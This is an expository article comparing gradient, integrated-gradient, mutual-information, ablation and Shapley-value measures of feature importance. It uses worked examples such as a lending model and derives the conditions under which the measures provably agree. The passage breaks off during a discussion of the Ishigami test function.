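# When gradient attributions and information-theoretic measures agree about what a model uses

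## Four ways to measure what a model uses

A neural network computes an output, such as a credit score or the next word of a text, from an input with many parts. Feature attribution scores those parts, or parts of the network itself, by how much they matter to the output. Most scores in use belong to four families. Gradients come from calculus, and mutual information comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Ablation comes from the experimental practice of removing a part to see what stops working. The Shapley value comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on how players in a cooperative game should divide their winnings.

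Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's lending model relies on where applicants live. Here, a model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. The model is $f(x) = 2x_1$, where $x_1$ is the applicant's income. The bank also records $x_2$, the average income of the applicant's neighbourhood, but the model doesn't use it. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. By the definition, this model does not rely on neighbourhood. Yet mutual information and one common version of the Shapley value, even when calculated correctly, give neighbourhood a substantial score.

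Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, trace such conflicts to differences in what each score is meant to measure. They recommend first deciding what a score of zero would mean, because the measures differ more in that meaning than in their algebra.

### Gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to feature $i$,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ moves a tiny distance and the other features stay put. It measures local sensitivity. In the lending model it equals 2 for income and 0 for neighbourhood, whoever the applicant is. Its size depends on units (switching from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies it by a thousand), so researchers often use gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, in which the units cancel. For a linear model whose inputs need no rescaling, that product is just the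 coefficient times the feature's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered it a reasonable place to start with deep networks too.

The gradient is only a starting point, because outputs can flatten out. Their example is the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output depends only on $x$. Raskutti and colleagues describe two implications: a function that ignores a feature everywhere also ignores it near any particular input, and a function that ignores it near an input has a zero derivative there. The reverse implications do not hold, so a zero gradient at one input cannot rule out that the model uses the feature.

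Integrated gradients repair the flat spot by looking along a whole path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline, a value that stands for a feature being absent, such as a black image or a zero vector for text. In practice, one computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the straight line from baseline to input, averages the results, and multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. In the flat example, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½ and the difference is 2, so the attribution is 1, equal to the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

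The drawback of integrated gradients is that the attributions depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs between baseline and input. So a zero from integrated gradients may only mean that this applicant matches the baseline on that feature.

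### Mutual information

Gradients need only a function. Mutual information needs a population, because it measures statistical association between two variables:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right] = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

$H(Y)$ is entropy, the uncertainty about $Y$, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty left after $X$ is known. The difference, $H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It detects relationships of any shape and doesn't change if either variable is invertibly rescaled.

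The conditional form starts from what the other features, $X_{-j}$, already reveal:

$$I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j}) = H(Y\mid X_{-j}) - H(Y\mid X_j, X_{-j}).$$

In the lending model, neighbourhood carries $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.9^2) \approx 0.83$ nats about the output, but none once income is known. This is redundancy, information that several variables each carry alone. Synergy is information that variables carry only jointly. For example, if the output is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ, neither coin alone tells you anything about the output, but once you know one coin, the other determines it. Suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the target but help prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, also score zero alone and above zero once that feature is known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) therefore warns that unconditional association does not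 imply conditional association, or the reverse.

The choice of $Y$ also matters. If $Y$ is the true label, such as whether the applicant defaulted, then $I(X_j;Y)$ describes the data. Anyone could compute it before a model exists, and it is the same whether the model uses the feature, ignores it or rejects every applicant. If we use the model's output $\hat Y$ instead, then $I(X_j;\hat Y)$ describes the model together with the applicants the bank uses it on. It is zero for a model that rejects every applicant.

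Even mutual information with the model's output does not measure reliance, because it can be high for a feature the model does not use. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity, a fairness criterion, is the condition $I(A;\hat Y)=0$ for a protected attribute $A$. If neighbourhood were such an attribute, the lending model would fail the criterion by 0.83 nats, even though it does not use the neighbourhood column. This number is useful for checking whether decisions track neighbourhood across the population, but it does not measure how the decision would change for one applicant who moved house on the same income.

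### Estimating mutual information in a network

For a yes-or-no feature and a yes-or-no decision, estimating mutual information is mostly counting. Continuous variables are harder, and sometimes the mutual information itself is useless. For example, the lending model's output is exactly $2X_1$, where $X_1$ is the continuous feature it uses. The output therefore determines $X_1$ exactly, and $I(X_1;\hat Y)$ is infinite. It would also be infinite for $f = 0.001x_1$, even though that output changes far less with $X_1$.

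Hidden layers have the same problem. Several studies had reported that the information a layer holds about the input falls during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that this information cannot fall in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh. With continuous inputs the information is infinite. With a finite list of inputs it equals the entropy of the list, for practically any setting of the weights. The earlier studies had plotted a binned estimate, which divides each neuron's range into intervals and counts how often activations land in each. When Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the bins for a network with 4,096 possible inputs, the estimates converged on $\ln 4096 \approx 8.3$ nats, the entropy of the list. If the bins are too large, most data points can fall into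 a single bin and drive the estimate towards zero, as *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) illustrates. Binned estimates do track how tightly a network clusters its inputs, but at a resolution the researcher chose.

Adding noise is a cleaner remedy. Goldfeld and colleagues added a small amount of Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, which makes the information finite and dependent on the weights. On handwritten digits, the network made about 50 errors with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1, as it did without noise, but roughly 2,200 with 0.5. The method needs many samples. In one experiment, their theorem required four billion for an estimation error of about 0.8 nats, but they used four million after checking that more did not change the result. The estimate describes the noisy network, so it applies to the original only as far as the two behave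 alike.

Much of this trouble disappears when one of the variables is a label with a handful of classes, because the information can never exceed the label's entropy. The usual tool is then a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property $T$ from a model's activations $R$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, spell out why its performance gives a lower bound. The probe's average log loss, its cross-entropy $H_q(T\mid R)$, equals the true remaining uncertainty $H(T\mid R)$ plus a penalty for the probe's own errors, and that penalty is never negative. Therefore

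$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

If a property is evenly split between two values, its entropy is 1 bit. A probe that predicts it with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits on fresh data therefore shows that the activations hold at least 0.7 bits of information about it, though this figure is approximate because the data are finite. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because a better probe might succeed. Researchers call a property decodable when a probe can predict it from the activations, whether or not the model relies on it. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a language model's activations are computed from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence did.

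General-purpose estimators of mutual information have limits too. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares nearest-neighbour methods, methods that train a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, and methods built on generative models, and finds that none is best in every case. One barrier is that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the true mutual information, which makes strong dependence, usually what researchers are looking for, the hardest to estimate.

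### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation follows the definition of reliance most directly: change the thing and look. For a feature or an internal activation $a$ and a replacement value $\tilde a$, the effect is

$$\Delta = f(x) - f(x;\, a \leftarrow \tilde a),$$

or the corresponding rise in loss over a dataset. The replacement may be zero, the average value of $a$ or a value drawn from another input (resampling). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average to zero, on the grounds that zero has no special meaning for most activations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that averaging the activation and averaging the effects of many resampled activations are different operations. A small case makes the gap plain. Let the output be $a^2$, with $a$ equal to 1 or −1 equally often. Mean ablation sets $a$ to 0 and the output falls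 from 1 to 0. Resampling swaps 1 for −1 or leaves it alone, and the output never moves. Whether the model "relies on" $a$ depends here on which changes count.

In an older sense of "ablation," researchers delete a feature and train a new model without it. The resulting rise in error shows whether other features could replace the deleted one. Two perfectly correlated features would both look dispensable, regardless of how the original model uses them.

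Activation patching is a more controlled form of ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and record how far the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for each component shows where the model handles the identity of the landmark. Components that handle the English language, or the fact that the prompt concerns a location, stay the same in both runs, so patching them does not shift the answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a finer variant that overwrites an activation only as input to one particular later component. Since each measurement requires a run of the model, researchers often estimate the effects from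 gradients instead, which is called attribution patching.

Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting just one changes nothing, so testing each in turn makes both appear unused. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the Hydra effect work for a case in which later components compensated for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. They also stress that a patching result holds only for the prompts tested. A null result from ablating one component on one set of prompts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but a clear positive result is strong evidence if the replacement value was reasonable.

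### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides an output among features as shares of credit. Add the features one at a time in some order, note how much the total rises when feature $i$ arrives, and average that marginal contribution over all possible orders. With $d$ features in the set $N$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

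The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. Exact computation takes $2^d$ evaluations, so beyond 20 or so features people sample orders. Averaging over orders can also give different attributions from integrated gradients. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients give all the attribution to $x_1$, which sets the minimum, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½.

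The formula does not specify the value function $v(S)$, which gives the worth of a set of features when the others are removed. A network cannot run with inputs missing, so the missing features need replacement values. One can insert baseline values, draw the missing features from the population without regard to the known ones (the interventional choice), or average over people who match the known features (the conditional or observational choice).

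For an applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the conditional and interventional choices give neighbourhood different values in the lending model. Under the conditional choice, knowing only the neighbourhood raises the expected output from 0 to 1.8, because people in such neighbourhoods tend to earn more. Neighbourhood therefore contributes 1.8 when it is added before income and nothing when it is added after, which averages to 0.9. Income gets the remaining 1.1. Under the interventional choice, neighbourhood contributes nothing in either order, and income gets 2.

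The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index zero, while observational ones gave it a nonzero value because it correlates with features the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found nonzero conditional scores for seven features that a diabetes model did not use, and warned that a fairness analyst could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model is sensitive to a forbidden attribute.

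Critics of the interventional choice usually object that it feeds the model impossible inputs, such as a 90-year-old with the weight of a newborn, on which its behaviour may mean little. Chen and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose, and they favour the interventional one for explaining a particular lender's model. In their test on loan data, setting features to their average in the order of the interventional scores lowered the predicted odds of default far more than following the observational order. This is to be expected because the test is itself an intervention, but applicants also want to know how changing their features would affect the prediction.

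The table below shows what the auditor of the lending model would see. The mutual information rows describe the population, and the other rows describe the applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, using 0 as both the baseline and the average.

| Measure | What it captures | Income | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | local sensitivity | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | sensitivity along a path | 2 | 0 |
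| Mutual information with output | association | infinite | 0.83 nats |
| Conditional mutual information with output | association beyond the other feature | infinite | 0 |
| Mean ablation | effect of a change | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value, interventional | share of credit | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional | share of credit | 1.1 | 0.9 |

### One prediction or many, inputs or components

Gradients and most Shapley values are local, meaning they explain one prediction. Mutual information is global, an average over a distribution. Ablation can be either. Turning local scores into a global one requires deciding whether to keep their signs, because positive and negative scores cancel. In the lending model, integrated gradients for income average to zero over the population, while their absolute values average about 1.6. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance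 Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) instead apply the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. For an ideal model and the right loss function, the result is a weighted average of conditional mutual informations, one of several cases in which measures from different families provably coincide. Any global average can hide a rare dependence, because a feature that decides one application in ten thousand will score close to zero.

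All four measures also apply to internal components, such as neurons or attention heads (the units through which a language model moves information between words). *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that work on inputs and work on components use much the same techniques and differ mainly in what they score. That difference still matters for an audit. A lending model may have a gender column that an auditor can change, but a language model has only words from which gender might be inferred, so the auditor has to construct pairs of prompts or look for the property among the activations. An auditor who finds a component that matters still has to establish what property it carries.

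### Comparing rankings

Nats, changes in log-odds and shares of credit have no common scale, so researchers usually compare the order in which two methods place the same items. The standard statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are $n$ items without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation is −1 when two rankings are reversed, 1 when they are identical, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If two rankings of four features differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 0.8. Kendall's $\tau$, a related measure, is based on the number of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order.

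Agreement is often modest. According to Sarpong and Commey, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 across six attribution methods and four tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scored the components of several language models with two fast approximations to activation patching and found a mean correlation of 0.36 on the same examples. For the same task, the two methods' sets of most important components shared 23% of their combined members. Under one of those methods, the sets for two different tasks shared 56%, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

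A low rank correlation can exaggerate a disagreement, though, because tiny differences reshuffle the ranks when many items have nearly equal scores. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) therefore recommends the Pearson correlation of the raw scores. Another approach is to compare only the $k$ highest-ranked features, as four of the six agreement measures in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) do.

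A high correlation can also mislead. Every row of the lending table ranks income above neighbourhood, so the rank correlation between any two rows is 1. But neighbourhood scores zero in some rows but not in others, and the auditor wanted to know whether it scores zero.

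## Conditions under which the measures provably agree

Measures can agree on a ranking while the sizes of their scores differ a good deal. A linear example, small enough to solve by hand, shows both. Let

$$Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $X_1$, $X_2$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the model has learned the best available prediction, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$.

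### A linear example

The gradients with respect to $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 2 and 1 at every input. The intact model's error is $\varepsilon$, which has a mean square of 1. Setting $X_1$ to its mean of 0 reduces the prediction to $X_2$. The error is then $2X_1 + \varepsilon$, with mean square $4 + 1 = 5$, so ablating $X_1$ adds 4 to the mean squared error. Ablating $X_2$ leaves an error of $X_2 + \varepsilon$, with mean square 2, and so adds 1. Resampling an input instead of setting it to its mean doubles both increases, because the replacement value adds its own variance.

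For normal variables, the information that a set of features $X_S$ carries about $Y$ depends only on how much variance it removes:

$$I(Y;X_S) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_S)}.$$

The variance of $Y$ is $4+1+1=6$. Knowing $X_1$ leaves a variance of 2, knowing $X_2$ leaves 5, and knowing both leaves 1. So $X_1$ alone carries $\tfrac12\ln 3 = 0.549$ nats of information about $Y$, $X_2$ alone carries $\tfrac12\ln\tfrac65 = 0.091$, and the pair carries $\tfrac12\ln 6 = 0.896$.

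The separate amounts add up to only 0.640. The function contains no interaction at all, yet some of the information is synergistic, because an unknown $X_2$ acts as extra noise for anyone trying to predict $Y$ from $X_1$. Once $X_2$ is available, $X_1$ contributes $\tfrac12\ln 5 = 0.805$ nats; once $X_1$ is available, $X_2$ contributes $\tfrac12\ln 2 = 0.347$. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

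$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.549+0.805) = 0.677, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.091+0.347) = 0.219.$$

These sum to 0.896, the information in the pair.

| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Mean ablation, rise in squared error | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Resampling ablation, rise in squared error | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Mutual information with $Y$ (nats) | 0.549 | 0.091 | 6.0 |
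| Conditional mutual information with $Y$ (nats) | 0.805 | 0.347 | 2.3 |
| Shapley value of mutual information (nats) | 0.677 | 0.219 | 3.1 |

Every row ranks $X_1$ first, but how many times as important it is depends on the measure, and the table gives five different ratios. The ratio for mutual information also depends on the noise. If the noise variance were 100 instead of 1, the two features would carry 0.0194 and 0.0048 nats, a ratio of about 4, while the gradients would stay at 2 and 1.

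The ranks also match partly because the variances are equal. With coefficients $a_i$, every row except the gradient increases with $a_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$, while the gradient is $a_i$. If $X_2$ had a standard deviation of 3, mean ablation would give 4 for $X_1$ and 9 for $X_2$, and the mutual informations would be 0.168 and 0.515 nats. Both measures would then rank $X_2$ first, while the gradients would still rank $X_1$ first. Multiplying each gradient by its feature's standard deviation restores the agreement.

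The ranking holds across the population, but individual inputs can reverse it. For an input with $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 1$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives contributions of 0.4 and 1. Squaring these contributions and averaging over the population gives 4 and 1, the same values as mean ablation. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, also derives these values using Shapley values. In a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ for the output's variance is $a_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$.

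This makes the linear case a useful test, because the correct answer is known. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) simulated five independent normal features with coefficients 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, for which the squared-error Shapley importances are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Over 100 repetitions with 500 samples each, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time, including for the two features with zero coefficients.

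### Linear models, and what interactions change

For a single input, the scores compared with one another are gradient times input, integrated gradients, the Shapley value and occlusion, which is ablation of one input at a time to a fixed baseline value. All of them bear on reliance: how the output differs from what it would have been at the baseline. For a smooth function they also share a form. Each equals the distance $x_i - b_i$ between the input and the baseline, times an average of the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$. They differ in where they take the average:

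- Gradient times input uses the derivative at the input itself, with an implicit baseline of zero.
- Occlusion averages it while feature $i$ alone moves from baseline to input and the other features keep their actual values.
- Integrated gradients average it along the diagonal, with all features moving together.
- The Shapley value averages it along the edges of the box between baseline and input, because each marginal contribution moves one feature while every other feature sits at either its actual or its baseline value.

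In a linear model the derivative $a_i$ is the same everywhere, so averaging it over different points makes no difference, and all four scores equal $a_i(x_i - b_i)$. If the derivative varies by at most $\delta$ within the box, any two of the scores differ by at most $\delta\,|x_i - b_i|$, so nearly linear networks give nearly equal scores.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of this equivalence for a zero baseline. It covers gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, and two methods that pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer (LRP and DeepLIFT). A method satisfies their Sensitivity-$n$ property if, for every set of $n$ features, the attributions sum to the change in output when all $n$ features are set to zero. Occlusion satisfies it for $n=1$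 by construction. Integrated gradients satisfy it when $n$ is the total number of features, which is the completeness property. They showed that all five methods satisfy it for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and that the five methods then give the same attributions.

Shapley values were not in that comparison, but they can also match the other scores in a linear model, because a feature's marginal contribution is the same whatever order the features are added in. With an interventional value function, they match if the baseline is the population mean, even when the features are correlated, but with a conditional value function they match only if the features are independent, as the lending model illustrated. The scores must also use the same baseline, even in a linear model. For example, a feature with coefficient 1, value 3 and population mean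 5 scores 3 against a baseline of zero and −2 against the population mean.

The raw gradient is not part of the equivalence. Ancona and colleagues give the example of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, for someone who put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. The contributions are \$105,000 and \$10,000, so most of the capital came from the first. The two measures rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct because they measure different things.

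Real networks are occasionally linear enough for the theorem to apply. To test this, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of $n$ inputs, for many values of $n$, and correlated each set's summed attributions with the measured change in output, averaging over a thousand examples. For a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, all the methods gave the same attributions, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every $n$. Each word contributed to the classification regardless of its context. This was not true of a recurrent network with the same 87.3% accuracy on the same reviews, where DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave different attributions. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change. Networks with equal accuracy can therefore differ in whether the measures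 agree. The correlation test can check for agreement using only forward passes and the attributions.

The theorem's proof has a gap because it assumes that any departure from linearity shows up as an interaction between two features. The function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is a counterexample. It is curved, but removing both features has exactly the sum of the separate effects. Curvature and interaction also make different methods disagree. For $f = x_1^2 + 1.5x_2$ at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give 1 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. Gradient times input gives 2 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking.

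Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, keep the two apart. They expand the network's output as a Taylor series around the baseline and sort the terms by which features appear in them:

$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi_i + \sum_{|S|>1} J_S.$$

The independent effect $\psi_i$ collects every term that contains feature $i$ alone, to whatever power. The interaction effect $J_S$ collects the terms that contain exactly the features in $S$. Occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all credit $\psi_i$ to feature $i$ in full, and differ only in how they share out the interactions:

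| Method | Share of an interaction $J_S$ that each member receives |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | all of it |
| Integrated gradients | in proportion to the feature's power in each term |
| Shapley value | an equal share, $1/\lvert S\rvert$ |

For the term $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$, integrated gradients assign the three features two fifths, one fifth and two fifths of the effect, the Shapley value assigns each a third, and occlusion assigns the whole effect to each, for a total of three times the effect. The three methods therefore agree when the features don't interact, even if the function is nonlinear in each feature. Gradient times input agrees with them only if the function is also linear, because it treats the network as linear.

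The measures also agree partially in this framework if all the features in each interaction appear with the same power. The proportional shares are then equal, so integrated gradients equal the Shapley value. Deng and colleagues use a scene classifier whose "study room" score is $3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three objects present, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give the book 3.67 and the desk and lamp 0.67 each. Occlusion gives 5, 2 and 2. The ranking is the same because each occlusion score is 1.33 higher than the Shapley value. In general, a feature's occlusion score exceeds its Shapley value by the sum of $J_S(1-1/|S|)$ over the interactions it takes part in, so occlusion can reverse the order of two features only if these sums differ by more than their Shapley values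 do.

A researcher can measure those interactions without computing any Taylor series. Deng and colleagues prove that $J_S$ equals a quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which is a signed sum of ablation results. For two features, with every other feature at its baseline, the dividend is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. But the number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, so nobody can check them all in a large network.

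Their numerical check of the framework is encouraging but narrow. Using only first- and second-order terms, they reproduced the actual attributions of a small sigmoid network on handwritten digits with average errors below 3%. However, they generated the baseline by adding random noise to the input, so the result does not establish that two orders are enough for a distant baseline such as a black image. ReLU networks have no Taylor series at their kinks, and for these they offer the framework as insight from a smooth approximation.

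Ancona and colleagues show how interactions can affect a ranking. They deleted pixels from a handwritten zero in the order that each method ranked them. Occlusion's order changed the output more at first, but after about 20 deletions the integrated-gradients order changed it more. Their explanation is that no single pixel in a uniform area matters much while its neighbours remain, so occlusion gives each a low score, even though deleting several together changes the output.

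### Gradients as a ceiling on the effect of resampling

For nonlinear models with interactions, exact equality is too much to ask, and the useful theorems are inequalities over a population of inputs. They come from sensitivity analysis, a field in which engineers study which uncertain inputs drive a simulation. Its standard measure is the total variance effect of input $i$,

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-i})\big],$$

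the variance that remains in the output, on average, for someone who knows every other input.

When the inputs are independent, resampling ablation measures $V_i$ up to a factor of 2. With the other inputs fixed, two independent draws of $X_i$ give two independent outputs. If the variance of those outputs is $v$, their mean squared difference is $2v$. Averaged over the other inputs, resampling $X_i$ therefore changes the output by $2V_i$ in mean square. In the linear example, $V_1 = 4$ and resampling gave 8.

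Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, explain how gradients limit this quantity:

$$V_i \;\le\; C_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

The constant $C_i$ depends on the distribution of $X_i$ but not on the model. The argument starts from the Poincaré inequality for a function $h$ of one variable, $\mathrm{Var}(h) \le C\,\mathbb{E}[h'^2]$. Informally, a function with a small slope stays close to its average. We fix all the inputs except $X_i$, so that $f$ becomes a function of one variable, then apply the inequality and average over the fixed inputs. One reason the theorem assumes independent inputs is that this step needs $X_i$ to have the same distribution, and so the same constant, whatever the other inputs are.

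For a normal input, the best constant is the variance $\sigma_i^2$. No distribution has a constant smaller than its variance. In the linear example, the inequality becomes $4 \le 1\times 4$ for $X_1$ and $1 \le 1\times 1$ for $X_2$, with equality in both cases.

If the theorem's conditions hold and the mean squared gradient over the population is close to zero, then resampling the input barely changes the output on average. An auditor cannot conclude this from the gradient at a single point. Roustant and colleagues suggest treating an input as unimportant if the theorem's upper bound is below, say, 5% of the output's total variance. A large mean squared gradient, however, does not show that an input has a large effect. For a standard normal input $x$, the function $0.01\sin(1000x)$ has a mean squared gradient of about 50 but a variance of only 0.00005, because it oscillates rapidly with a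 small amplitude.

The guarantee can also fail because no finite constant exists. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input distributed uniformly over two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A smooth function can equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, rising only in the gap between them. Its gradient is zero at every value the input takes, yet the output depends entirely on the input. A saturated classifier with two well-separated groups of data comes close to this case, so a small average gradient there does little to rule out dependence on the input.

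The choice of units also affects how tight the ceiling is. For $x_1 + x_2$ with independent standard normal inputs, each input accounts for half of the variance, and the ceiling is exactly half. Recording the same inputs as percentiles leaves the total variance effects unchanged but makes the mean squared gradients, and therefore the ceiling, infinite, because a tiny step in percentile near 0 or 100 is a huge step in the original units.

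### A ceiling on entropy

Variance is only one way to measure how much an output varies. Yang (2025), in *Derivative Based Global Sensitivity Analysis and Its Entropic Link*, proved a similar inequality for entropy. For an output $Y = g(X)$,

$$H(Y\mid X_{-i}) \;\le\; H(X_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left|\frac{\partial g(X)}{\partial x_i}\right|\right].$$

The left side is the total-effect entropy, the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows every other input. When the model is deterministic, the conditional mutual information $I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})$ can be infinite, as in the lending model. If one adds noise that is independent of the inputs to the output, the conditional mutual information becomes the total-effect entropy minus the entropy of the noise. The noise entropy is the same for every feature, so the two quantities rank features identically.

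The proof takes $i=1$ and replaces the list of variables $(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_d)$ with $(Y, X_2, \dots, X_d)$. Only the first variable changes, so the determinant of the matrix of derivatives is just $\partial g/\partial x_1$. The standard rule for a change of variables then gives

$$H(Y, X_{-1}) \;\le\; H(X) + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left|\frac{\partial g(X)}{\partial x_1}\right|\right].$$

Equality holds if the change is one-to-one; otherwise several inputs map to the same output and some entropy is lost. The left side equals $H(Y\mid X_{-1}) + H(X_{-1})$. On the right, $H(X)$ is at most $H(X_1) + H(X_{-1})$. Subtracting $H(X_{-1})$ from both sides gives the result.

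Unlike the Poincaré bound, this bound holds even when the inputs are dependent, but it is exact only if the inputs are independent and the function is one-to-one in the input concerned. Yang checked monotonic functions with independent inputs by hand and found equality in each. For $x_1 + 3x_2$ with inputs uniform between 0 and 1, both sides are 0 for the first input and $\ln 3$ for the second. For $x_1x_2$, both sides are −1 for both inputs.

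Entropies of continuous variables can be negative, as the last case shows, so Yang takes exponentials. The exponential of an entropy behaves like the effective width of a distribution, and for a uniform distribution it is exactly the width. Since the exponential of an average logarithm never exceeds the root mean square, the squared form of the bound also holds with mean squared gradients:

$$e^{2H(Y\mid X_{-i})} \;\le\; e^{2H(X_i)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial g(X)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

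For a linear function of independent normal inputs, this reduces to the Poincaré bound again, $V_i \le \sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[(\partial g/\partial x_i)^2]$, which gives another link between the families in the linear-Gaussian case.

An upper bound on an index need not rank inputs in the same order as the index, so Yang tested whether this one does, using 1,000 random functions of three independent uniform inputs. The functions were built from nine ingredients, including powers, an exponential, a sine wave and a step. The bound ranked all three inputs in the same order as the entropy index for about three quarters of the functions, whereas a random ordering would match one time in six. The two agreed on the most influential or least influential input for well over 80% of the functions. Estimating the gradients took 100 samples per function, and estimating the entropies took 100 million. Mean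 squared gradients agreed with the entropy index less often than the average log gradient did.

Three inputs are very few, and the entropies themselves were hard to estimate. One of Yang's test cases, the Ishigami function, shows the difficulty and also how far valid bounds can part company over a ranking. It is

$$y = \sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2 + 0.1\,x_3^4\sin x_1,$$

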